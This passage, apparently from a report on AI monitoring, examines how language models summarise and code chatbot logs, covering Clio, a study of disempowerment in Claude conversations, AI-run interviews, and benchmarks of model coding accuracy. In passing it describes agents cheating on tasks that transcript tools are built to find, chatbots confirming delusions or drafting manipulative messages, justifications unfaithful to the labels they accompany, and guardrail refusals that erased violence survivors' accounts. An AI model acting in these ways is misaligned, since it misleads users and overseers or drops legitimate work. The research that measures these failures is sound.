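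The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers had often flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, probably because a list of weapons and damage resembles violent content out of context. They had also flagged people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because CVs are full of personal details and the classifiers are meant to detect attempts to track people. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation. The Dungeons & Dragons error is a failure to recognise a convention, much like mistaking a wink for a twitch. Correcting it took no fieldwork, because anyone who knew the game could see the problem once Clio had put the conversations side by side.

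Clustering can also supply context that an ethnographer closely reading one conversation would lack. Clio found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, spread across many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they suggested a network of automated accounts producing spam, which staff confirmed by investigating the accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Clio's summarising model may misunderstand slang or miss sarcasm. Clio may miss a harmful project if the user lies about its purpose or spreads it over several requests to different models. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot observe what people do after they close the chat. The researchers recommend combining Clio with surveys and qualitative studies, and regard its output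 as leads to investigate.

### Rating conversations for disempowerment

The most interpretive use of Clio so far came in January 2026, when Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone who loves a forest is too busy to write to the council about a plan to clear it, and asks a chatbot to write the letter. If the letter doesn't express what they think, they have been disempowered, even though they could have written one that did.

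A reader can't apply this definition to a log without knowing the user's values, which the log rarely contains. The researchers therefore measured the potential for disempowerment. They defined three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot could lead the user into false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot.
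- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

They compare this to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is disempowered depends on how the doctor behaves. They also rated four conditions that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

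Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", using written schemas that work like codebooks. For reality distortion, "mild" includes a chatbot that leaves a minor factual error uncorrected, and "severe" includes one that confirms a delusion. Under the schema, the model should consider how much is at stake, how confidently the chatbot spoke and whether the user pushed back, and disregard role-play that the user knows is role-play. To set the boundaries between levels, the researchers had another model invent examples for one of themselves to judge. Opus also described the behaviour it found, and the team clustered and summarised those descriptions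 as in Clio.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe ratings, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Some form of moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

The study also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, Opus found users who had acted on a false belief. In 0.018%, it found users who regretted sending a message the chatbot had written, or similar cases of misaligned action. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher. A user who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot, and most users who had taken on distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

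The human validation was small. One person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human label was "severe". The researchers had only a handful of positive examples against which to check the markers of actual harm.

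Small samples are especially a problem when the behaviour is rare. A rate of 0.076% amounts to roughly 1,100 conversations. Opus could have produced about that many by wrongly rating 1% of the screened conversations as severe, and 50 test conversations are far too few to rule out a 1% error. The screening model could also have made the count too low, since it removed about 12% of the relevant conversations in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise. The contrast between relationships and software is probably more reliable, although misreadings would also tend to occur in personal conversations, where there is more to misread.

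Some of the misreadings appeared in the clusters. The researchers had designed one scale to find users who submit to the AI, but Opus also flagged users who made the AI call *them* "Master". A related cluster summary, about users who address the chatbot as their master, mentions 15 to 20 cases of phrases like "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in the chatbot's own replies. The model's summary describes these phrases as a sign of an established hierarchy, but they might be devotion, a programmer's joke, or a forgotten line in a settings file.

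### One cluster summary, line by line

Another of the study's summaries describes people who behave much like the user with the six o'clock messages. Opus had rated the summarized conversations as severe for action distortion potential. The table covers the summary's claims in order.

| Claim in the summary | Basis in the log | What a thick account would add |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges | The log records this directly | Why the user began asking, and whether the exchanges took one bad night or several months |
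| It gave instructions on timing, such as waiting three or four hours | The log records this directly | What a silence of three hours means to these two people |
| Its strategies included psychological manipulation | A model judged the advice to be manipulative | What the user hoped for, and how the other person took it |
| Users accepted the texts with little or no change | The log may contain "perfect" or a pasted reply, but not the message as sent | The real message, with any changes the user made on the phone |
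| Users returned at once for more, without learning to communicate for themselves | The log records the return; the model inferred the lack of learning from one conversation | How the user talks to the same person face to face, then and a year later |

All five claims have the same confident tone, although the first two are thin descriptions and the last is a judgment about someone's personal development. An analyst who had only the summary could not easily tell which parts are record and which are interpretation. The summary is already thick in one sense, because "manipulation" describes what an act means. But that meaning comes from the schema and the model, and none of the people involved has confirmed it.

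The summary also merges many people into "users", who could include the anxious person, the second-language speaker and perhaps the novelist. They could also include the manipulator, unless he was open enough about his aims for the screening model to remove him. The phrases in quotation marks are unreliable as evidence because, to protect privacy, the researchers had the model supply illustrative quotes that are not verbatim. Ethnographers quote people partly so that readers can disagree with the interpretation, and a reader can't do that with a quote that a model composed. Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

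A safety team can still learn from the summary that this behaviour recurs and get some idea of where to look for it, which a field study of one couple could not have shown.

### Other developers and agent transcripts

Researchers had sorted chatbot conversations by machine before Anthropic did. Tamkin and colleagues cite earlier work on 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which produced 25 broad categories of use, and on 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger OpenAI study, used automated classifiers to sort messages by purpose, such as asking for information, getting a task done, or expressing oneself. Those categories are thinner than the disempowerment scales and therefore easier to apply consistently.

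*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, is closer to what thick description would need. It combined automated labels for emotional content with a survey of more than 4,000 users and a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants, so the researchers could compare what people typed with how they described themselves. Clio can't do this alone.

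Independent groups have mostly built tools for studying agents. Docent, which the non-profit lab Transluce released in 2025, lets an analyst ask a plain-language question about a large set of agent transcripts, such as whether an agent ever cheated on its task. A model reads the transcripts and returns the relevant passages, which the analyst can read in context. The analyst can also change a transcript partway through and rerun the agent from there, much as Anthropic's investigators did after the cybersecurity incidents.

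Unlike Clio's analysts, analysts who use such tools on test transcripts can usually read the text directly, because it rarely involves private users. A model can find the twenty passages worth reading, and a person can then read them in full and reject the model's interpretation. But an analyst who asks about cheating will get passages that look like cheating, and may never come across a kind of failure that nobody has named.

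### Interviews by chatbot

None of these tools lets researchers ask users what they meant. Anthropic (2025) set out to do that with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews in text. The company tried it on 1,250 people recruited through crowdwork platforms. Of these, 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists, and 125 worked in creative jobs such as writing and visual art.

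The tool works in three stages. Claude drafts an interview plan from the research goals, and human researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, asking everyone the same overall questions but basing follow-ups on their answers. Finally, a researcher works through the transcripts with Claude, while a separate tool groups the themes and counts how many people raised each one.

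Of those interviewed, 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them with a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations had put the two almost level, at 47% and 49%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts people and the other counts tasks, and the interviewees were not the users whose conversations were analysed. Anthropic's explanation is that a user may take a finished draft from the chatbot and spend an hour rewriting it, so that a collaboration looks like automation in the log. People may also like to think of themselves as being in charge. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions.

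In December 2025 Anthropic opened the interviewer to its own users for a week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the 80,508 people who took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. The company believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds the claim plausible and cites the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide as an earlier benchmark. The two are comparable in size, but not in depth if the new interviews were as short as those in the first test.

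Claude's classifiers assigned each person one main hope for AI but allowed several worries. The most common hope was professional excellence, at 19%. Follow-up questions changed many of the answers, though. People often began by talking about productivity, and when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some talked about their families. A worker in Colombia described being more efficient, then added that "last Tuesday it allowed me to cook with my mother". A log of this person's requests would have contained only the office work.

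The follow-ups may also have helped to produce these answers. Someone who says they want to automate their email, and is then asked what deeper hope lies behind that, will probably come up with one. Economists who run interviews of this kind try to limit the problem by instructing the model to let respondents bring up the relevant topics, to ask for examples when an answer is unclear, and never to suggest possible answers. Human interviewers learn the same rules, and a model can apply them in thousands of conversations at once.

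Some interviewees described effects that would not have appeared in any log. A user in South Korea had talked to Claude more and more while a friendship was under strain, and had felt understood. After the friendship ended, the user told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." The original conversations may well have looked like successful emotional support, and the user might have rated them highly at the time.

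Other researchers have also found people willing to open up to a chatbot. OpenResearch, a non-profit that studies cash payments to people on low incomes, added an optional chatbot conversation about stress to one of its surveys. *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) reports that about 79% of respondents chose to take part. Participants who began with a one-word answer often went on to explain how their money problems, health, work and caring duties were connected. Thick description needs this kind of context, and a questionnaire with one box for each problem would have recorded the problems separately.

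### Do people tell a chatbot what they think?

It is harder to tell whether the answers are honest. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) suggested in November that people may answer differently when a chatbot interviews them. Anthropic lists the same concern among the limits of its first test, since participants knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI. The interviewer also worked only in text, so it couldn't detect tone of voice or facial expression.

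Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% gave similar marks for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. These ratings show that people felt heard, but they may still have held something back. The transcripts contain signs of candour, at least about colleagues. A fact-checker who hides their use of AI at work told the interviewer, "A colleague recently said they hate AI and I just said nothing", evidently admitting to the chatbot what they had not told the colleague. A harder test would be whether people criticise Claude as freely to Claude as they would to someone else.

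The best experimental evidence comes from a study of political opinions. Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State University, describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and trade tariffs. They were randomly assigned to five groups, some of which talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions, while others filled in a standard survey. People gave the chatbot richer and more thoughtful answers, but explaining their reasons also seemed to push their opinions slightly further apart. A chatbot interviewer may therefore change the opinions it is meant to record, though human interviewers may have the same effect. Because the experiment compared the chatbot with a questionnaire, it doesn't show whether people are more or less honest with a machine than with a person.

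How openly people talk to an AI interviewer probably depends on the subject. Causal Map, which makes interview-analysis software, expects people to be franker with a machine about shameful or taboo subjects, but more guarded if they suspect they are being monitored. Causal Map has a commercial interest in the first claim, but the second is plausible and would be a problem for a safety team. Fast Company Middle East quotes a more basic objection from Gillen, a researcher at Northeastern University, who argues that a chatbot has nothing at stake in an interview and that this alone changes the responses. Tech Xplore's *AI interviewers can't connect with people the way human researchers can* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline, that such interviewers produce "only data, not meaning".

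The 80,508 interviewees were also a self-selected group, all Claude users who had accepted an invitation from Claude's developer. Anthropic (2026) commissioned an ordinary survey of 51,993 Americans, many of whom don't use AI, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used. When given a list of possible harms, 64% were worried about job losses. In the interviews, where people named their own concerns, 22% brought up jobs and the economy. The populations and questions both differ, so both figures may be right, but the gap shows how much a count of worries can depend on whether people are given a list.

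For monitoring, the larger gap is that these interviews were about AI in general. Nobody asked the participants about a particular conversation, so their answers can't show whether a classifier or a cluster summary interpreted it correctly. Anthropic has announced plans to interview scientists who receive its research grants about what they hope AI will do for their work, and then use its privacy-preserving analysis to see whether their conversations with Claude match. This is closer to what monitoring needs, but these scientists have little reason to hide what they are doing. A user whom a safety team asked about the six o'clock messages would have to wonder what would happen to their account if they gave the wrong answer.

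## How well do models code qualitative data, and what do they miss?

Clio's clusters, the disempowerment ratings and the themes from Anthropic's interviews depend on a model labelling text, which is a form of qualitative coding. Researchers usually test a model's labels by having trained people label the same passages and counting how often the two sets match. That count is easy to misread when what they are looking for is rare, as severe harm usually is in deployment monitoring.

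### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose a person and a model each read 1,000 transcripts and mark the concerning ones. Each marks 20, but only 10 transcripts are on both lists.

| | Model marks it | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Person marks it** | 10 | 10 |
| **Person does not** | 10 | 970 |

The model and the person gave the same label to 980 of the 1,000 transcripts, a raw agreement of 98%, but the model missed half of the 20 cases the person found. A model that marked nothing would have had the same raw agreement.

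Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement two coders would reach by chance if each of them handed out labels at random, at the rate they actually used them:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the chance that both mark a given transcript is 0.02 × 0.02 and that neither does is 0.98 × 0.98, so E is 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, which is what the model that marked nothing would score. Researchers commonly call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Weather forecasters use the same formula to judge predictions of rare events, as Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) point out in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*.

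Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, compares the observed disagreement between coders with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two coders and with missing labels. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative.

Neither number shows which kind of mistake a model makes. If the model had marked 60 transcripts, including all 20 that the person marked, kappa would be about 0.48, almost the same as before. A safety team would much prefer that model, because it missed nothing and the team could read the 40 false alarms and discard them.

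### Sorting refugees' needs

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on coding answers about unmet needs, a task that aid agencies often lack the staff to do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 150 answers in which invented refugees said which of their needs aid had not met. It worked from outlines that set the main need, any competing needs and how directly the speaker talked. Two coders with experience of humanitarian interviews assigned each answer to one of nine categories, such as food, physical safety or "other". They disagreed on 5.3% of the answers (alpha = 0.938), and a lead researcher settled those cases.

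Each model then applied the same codebook to every answer seven times, for 48,300 coding runs in all, and its most frequent label for each answer counted as its final label. The 46 "models" are different settings of 20 underlying models, many of which can reason at length before they answer. Of the 46, 32 were reliable by the usual threshold, six were tentative and eight unreliable. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, so it matched the reference labels almost as closely as the two people had matched each other. The lowest score was 0.169, for Mistral Large 3.

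The coders had also rated how much every other category mattered in each answer, so the researchers could distinguish near misses from serious errors. The 14 models they analyzed most closely, each at its best setting, identified the main need in 82% to 93% of runs. Most of their errors were near misses, in which the model chose another need that the speaker had presented as important. In 0.1% to 3.6% of runs, the label had no connection to the answer.

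The researchers then scored the 14 models separately on four kinds of difficult answer, with a lower bar for two of them.

| Kind of answer | Number of answers | Share correct needed to count as strong | Strong models, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main need implied, or buried under other matters | 36 | Above 75% | 4 |
| Slang or metaphor | 47 | Above 75% | 3 |
| Discrimination is the main need | 19 | Above 91% | At least 6 |
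| Need outside the listed categories | 40 | Above 91% | 0 |

Six of the models labeled fewer than 80% of the answers about discrimination correctly. They tended to label the service that someone had been refused instead of the refusal. If a clinic turned a woman away because of her ethnic group, such a model would record a medical need, and the agency might send more medicine to a clinic that already had plenty. But there were only 19 such answers, so one or two labels can move a model from strong to moderate.

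Physical safety caused a disproportionate share of errors in 13 of the 14 models. Marston and colleagues suggest that people describe danger indirectly because naming it can be risky, and that they describe discrimination by telling what happened to them. Hunger is easier to state outright. Some of the weaker models relied on keywords and labelled answers as about education because they mentioned children.

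Anyone who chooses a model by its overall score can miss a specific weakness. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an alpha of 0.876 and was one of only seven models to keep unrelated labels below 1%, yet it was among the six that were weak on discrimination. A monitoring team has a similar problem because people often only hint at what they mean in the conversations it most needs to find.

Letting a model reason before answering usually helped. Marston and colleagues reported a gain of 10 to 15 points on a score that gives partial credit for near misses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from an alpha of 0.651 to 0.838. In their full results, mostly the weaker models improved this much. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about two points, and GPT-5.4 did best at its lowest reasoning setting and slightly worse at each higher one.

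There are reasons for caution about the high scores. Several of the researchers work for Kobo, whose data-collection platform includes an AI coding tool, so they had an interest in the outcome, although they published the results for every model. The larger problem is that the transcripts are synthetic. They may lack the translation errors, dialect and strong emotion found in real interviews, and text written by another model may be easier for models to code. All the answers were also in English.

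### Real messages and specialist comments

Agreement is much lower on real messages with a longer codebook. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) used 2,560 messages that educators sent to an AI platform for schools, which is close to what a monitoring team reads. Three trained people and five models coded the messages with a codebook of 72 labels, applying as many labels to each message as they thought fit. The researchers measured the overlap between two coders on each message as the number of labels both applied divided by the number either applied. This overlap averaged 0.52 between two people, but only 0.30 between a person and a model. Claude Opus 4.8 found half of the labels that people applied, and 42% of the labels it applied matched a person's. The models received each message without the rest of the conversation.

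The researchers then showed an education expert pairs of label sets for the same message without saying who had produced them. When the expert had a preference between human and model labels, they chose the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The models had evidently labelled many messages differently from the people but no worse, so agreement may not be the right test of quality. That conclusion rests on one expert's judgement.

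Models had more trouble with comments from a specialised field. Camporese and colleagues used 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether they had found a security flaw in a piece of code. Four people split the comments between them and applied nine labels, such as whether the student named a variable, mentioned a possible attack or sounded unsure. Each of four models then labelled one person's share at a time. Raw agreement with the people was between 74% and 86%, but kappa was only 0.26 for GPT-5, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max.

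Some of the mistakes came from misreading what students meant. GPT-5 and Claude sometimes took "it is likely that" as a sign that the student was unsure, where the human coders saw an ordinary way of stating an opinion. One student wrote that, by elimination, no other line seemed vulnerable. The student was reporting that they had found nothing, but DeepSeek also labelled the statement as describing the specific flaw.

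Other mistakes were probably clerical rather than interpretive. With one version of the instructions, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable, though a reader could check that label with almost no understanding of the comment. The models had to fill in a whole spreadsheet at once through a chat window, and the researchers had already excluded other models that returned the wrong number of rows. Labelling one comment at a time might have avoided some of these mistakes. The human benchmark, a kappa of 0.97 between people and their reviewers, was also generous, because the reviewers were checking labels that someone had already applied, which makes it easy to agree. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

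Better instructions helped only a little. Average kappa was 0.37 when the models had only the label names, and 0.42 when they also had definitions. It fell to 0.35 when the researchers added other people's completed labels as examples, and returned to 0.42 when they explained some conflicting cases. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested one model on transcripts from mathematics education, also found that prompts with instructions worked better than prompts without them. Asking the model to reason step by step sometimes lowered agreement if the researchers had not yet refined the prompt. Clear definitions seem worth writing, but further work on the prompt may not help.

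### When the model writes the codebook

All these tests used deductive coding, with labels that people had fixed in advance. Inductive coding is harder, because the model has to decide what is worth labelling. In *Evaluating LLM Assisted Qualitative Analysis in Medical Education Research*, Jennings, Zahn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do both kinds of coding on the same transcript. A journal published the study in August 2026 as *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues).

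Three people derived 49 codes from the transcript of a one-hour group discussion among four medical students about a tool that simulates patients. GPT-4o then decided whether each code applied to each of 48 excerpts, for a total of 2,352 decisions. It agreed with the people on 96% of them, with an average kappa of 0.71. Nearly all of that agreement was on codes that did not apply. People had applied a code 122 times. GPT-4o found 94 of those, or 77%, and applied codes another 57 times where people had not.

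GPT-4o produced 137 codes when it devised its own. Two of the researchers judged that 31% matched a human code, 26% were reasonable alternatives, and 42% were unreasonable, meaning the text did not support them or they made no sense. The model also missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those about the clinical skills the students had practised. The judges had helped write the human codebook and knew which codes were the model's, so they may have judged the model's codes too harshly. Even so, the gap between the two tasks is large.

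GPT-4o's errors in the deductive half are relevant to reading chat logs. One student described how the simulated patient had cut her off while she was explaining her diagnosis, and continued the story in her next turn. Human coders marked both turns as an encounter that ended too early, but GPT-4o marked only the first. It also miscoded suggestions as experiences. When a student proposed adding checkboxes to the tool, the model recorded that the student had practised combining information from several sources. In a chat log, the same mistake could lead a model to record that a user had said something to their partner when the user was only afraid of saying it.

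GPT-4o sometimes picked up things the human coders had missed. It applied the code for excitement to several long passages that they had left out, and the researchers reread these passages and agreed that many did sound excited.

*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026) describes a workflow meant to make a model's inductive coding easier to check. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, processed interviews in which Danes recalled family life between the 1950s and the 1970s. It read two questions and answers at a time, proposed codes and wrote a justification for each, then sorted the codes into themes. An ordinary program kept the links between themes, codes and the original words. An analyst who doubts a theme can therefore trace it back to what someone said, which is impossible with a cluster summary if a model made up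 its quotations.

On five test interviews, divided into 291 segments, the model produced 10 themes, while a human analyst produced 19. The model's largest theme contained 148 codes, compared with 54 in the analyst's largest. One of the model's themes, "Struggles in Education", included codes for economic hardship and for children's limited access to healthcare. Jeldtoft and Yousef think the procedure may partly explain this. The model compared each new code with its existing themes, so the early themes tended to absorb later codes.

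Two experts also rated the codes on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which codes came from the model. They gave the model 3.40 and people 3.13 for how well the codes covered the passage, and 3.80 and 2.73 for the justifications. They rated only five segments, so the scores are only suggestive. A well-written justification is also weak evidence that a code is right. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues found that some of GPT-4o's justifications were eloquent but unfaithful to the excerpt, and that in several cases the model applied a code while explaining why it did not apply.

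Another remedy is to let the model revise its codebook repeatedly. In *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this with five collections of text, including interviews with families affected by heart defects. On four of the five, revision significantly improved a combined quality score, mainly because more of the codes applied to text the model had not yet seen. The final themes still only loosely resembled those of human experts. They scored about 0.49 on a scale where 1 means the same wording or meaning, even though the researchers compared each theme with the closest expert theme. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

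### Do models narrow the range of codes?

The Danish result suggests that they do, and so does a study from Uganda. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compares two analyses of interviews with 17 women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that commonly causes incontinence. GPT-4o produced 39 codes, and a team of American and Ugandan researchers used 54. The team took some of its codes from theory and the interview questions, so the counts are not quite comparable. The researchers found the model's account generally accurate but lacking the depth and range of the human one.

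Other models produced far more codes than people did. GPT-4o produced 137 codes for the medical students' discussion, nearly three times the human number. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had small Llama models code interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violence in their communities. Three human coders had found 41 initial codes. The models produced 3,072 on average, and about 10% of those resembled a code in the human list.

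The two patterns are consistent if the narrowing happens when codes are merged. A model that reads a conversation in fragments labels every fragment, and a later step has to merge those labels into a set small enough for an analyst to use. Zhu and colleagues found that the best output from each model covered all 11 of the final human codes before clustering but fewer afterward. In one run, clustering placed the human code "Masculinity" with a group that the model had named "Racial profiling and police bias". Clio's clustering may well lose distinctions in the same way, but nobody has measured this by comparing its clusters with human codes.

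### Disability, dialect and violence

Merging matters most to people whose experience differs from the usual case. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) examines this through interviews with 31 disabled university students about trying out robots and voice assistants that offered them support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a researcher with expertise in disability each analysed the interviews.

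The researchers first checked whether the two analyses grouped the same passages together, regardless of what they called the groups. The score was 0.231 on a measure where 1 means identical grouping and 0 means no better than chance. For example, the human analysis had a theme called power, about whether the students felt in control, and the model split those passages across three of its own themes. It is hard to know how bad 0.231 is because no second person analysed the interviews, and two people might also have grouped the passages quite differently.

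The individual codes show more clearly what a model can miss. One student worried that robots might have hidden biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code was about ableism (prejudice against disabled people) and other biases, while the model's code was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". The model's code is accurate, but a later search of the codes for ableism would miss this student. Another student said that, as someone with anxiety, they found the robot's moving hands overwhelming. The model's code turned this into a statement about "anxious users".

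Markelius and colleagues examined only six passages in this way, those with the three most similar and the three least similar pairs of codes, and one person rated them. In at least one case, a reader could fairly prefer the model's code. A student said that the robot was encouraging, that it soothed anxiety and that it broke the options down. The human code covered only the last point, and the model's code covered the first two.

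Models can also misread dialect. In the study of survivors, the worst run of the smaller Llama model focused too heavily on features of the men's speech that differ from standard English, and treated them as the subject of the interviews. The models' guardrails, which make them refuse violent or sexual material, caused a worse problem by erasing substantial parts of the men's accounts. A monitoring tool that refused in this way would drop the conversations its operators most needed to see. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers chose them because they run on cheap hardware and keep sensitive interviews on university machines. Much larger models may read dialect better and refuse less, but the study did not test them.

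Errors of this kind can also distort comparisons between groups. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found that when language models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, their errors depended on who was speaking. If a model overlooked parents' hopes for their children more often when the parent had little schooling, for example, an analyst would wrongly conclude that such parents hoped for less, and a larger sample would only make the false finding look more certain. Simpler models trained on careful human labels were less biased. The language models in the study are long out of date, and a newer one may be biased in other ways or hardly at all, so a team would have to check the model it uses.

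None of these studies scored irony separately. The closest test is the humanitarian benchmark's test of slang and metaphor, where three of the 14 models got more than 75% right. Clio lost the mockery of "skill improvement", which shows that irony can be lost, but not how often this happens.

### Measured losses

Better models or better instructions have reduced some losses:

- **Labels with no basis in the text.** In the humanitarian benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unrelated label in 11.4% of runs without reasoning and in 0.1% with it.
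- **Inconsistency.** Reliable models in that benchmark gave an answer the same label in all seven runs, while Mistral Large 3 gave a third of the answers two or three different labels.
- **Missed codes.** On the educators' messages, GPT-4o found 27% of the labels that people had applied, and the newer GPT-5.5 found 48%. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, cite another study in which newer models agreed better with human coders.
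- **Errors that a second look can catch.** Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which kappa rose by 58% when models checked their own labels or each other's.

Other losses have persisted in models from 2026, or despite attempts to fix them:

- **Matters outside the codebook.** All 14 of the models that Marston and colleagues examined closely tended to force such answers into the nearest listed category.
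- **Danger that people only hint at.** Even the best model in the benchmark had trouble with physical safety.
- **Specific words.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced "ableism" with "discrimination" although the researchers had told it that the participants were disabled.
- **Meaning spread over several passages.** GPT-4o still missed context after DeRegnaucourt and colleagues gave it the surrounding excerpts. Salgado and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy falls as documents get longer.

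It is not yet clear whether current models refuse to code some data, misread dialect or merge distinct themes, because the studies that measured these problems used small or older models. A monitoring team that relies on a current model would need to repeat the tests on its own conversations.

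## Does interpretation need a person who can examine their own part in it?

The coding studies measured a model's labels against people's. Many qualitative researchers would reject that comparison because they don't think any coder can read a text's meaning without interpreting it. What researchers notice depends partly on who they are, and they are supposed to examine that influence. This is called reflexivity, and an anthropologist's account of his own mistake is probably the clearest introduction to it.

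Renato Rosaldo and his wife Michelle, both anthropologists, lived among the Ilongot people of the northern Philippines in the late 1960s. When he asked older men why they had gone headhunting, they said that rage at the death of someone close drove them to it. He wrote this down but thought it too simple, so he suggested to one man that a killing might cancel out an earlier death, as in a trade. The man did not recognise the idea. In 1981 Michelle Rosaldo fell to her death during fieldwork, and Rosaldo found that he was furious, partly with her for falling. He wrote in *Culture and Truth* (1989) that he began to grasp the force of the men's answer only then, some fourteen years after first recording it.

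Rosaldo's notes were the same as before. He concluded that as a young man with little experience of loss he had been badly placed to understand what the men told him, though he did not claim that his anger was identical to theirs. A language model coding those notes might have labelled the answer "grief", since it would have had no favoured theory to bias it. But Rosaldo had the word too, and he came to see how much it explained only because his own position changed.

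### Why reflexive researchers do not aim for accuracy

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out the best-known form of thematic analysis in 2006. The analyst gets to know the material, codes it, builds themes from the codes, checks the themes against the material, defines them and writes them up. Braun and Clarke now call their approach reflexive thematic analysis, which distinguishes it from versions that use a fixed codebook.

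Glessmer's post *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, on her blog about oceanography and teaching, summarises an editorial by Braun and Clarke. They hold that the meaning of a passage is not fixed inside it, so a code cannot be accurate in the way that a measurement can. They think analysts should use their subjectivity rather than try to remove it as bias. They also avoid saying that themes "emerge" from data, because they think the researcher makes them.

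In their healthcare example, "Good experiences in healthcare" is a topic, which anyone could have written down before reading the interviews. "Validation of my personhood" is a theme in their sense, because an analyst has to see that stories about quite different events share a meaning. Someone whom doctors have dismissed might see it sooner than someone who has always had good care. Another analyst might build a different theme from the same interviews and do equally good work.

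On this view, a high kappa shows that two coders learned to apply the same rules, which is not a goal of reflexive analysis. Braun and Clarke accept that other researchers may want codebooks and agreement scores. They object to mixing that approach, known as "small q" (treating qualitative data descriptively), with "Big Q" (treating analysis as interpretation throughout).

Clio's cluster titles are small q, so it makes sense to ask how accurate they are. The disempowerment ratings are harder to classify. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude a fixed scale and counted the results, as a small-q study would, but one question was whether people's value judgments were authentically their own, and two careful readers could disagree about that without either making an error.

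### What the open letter rejects

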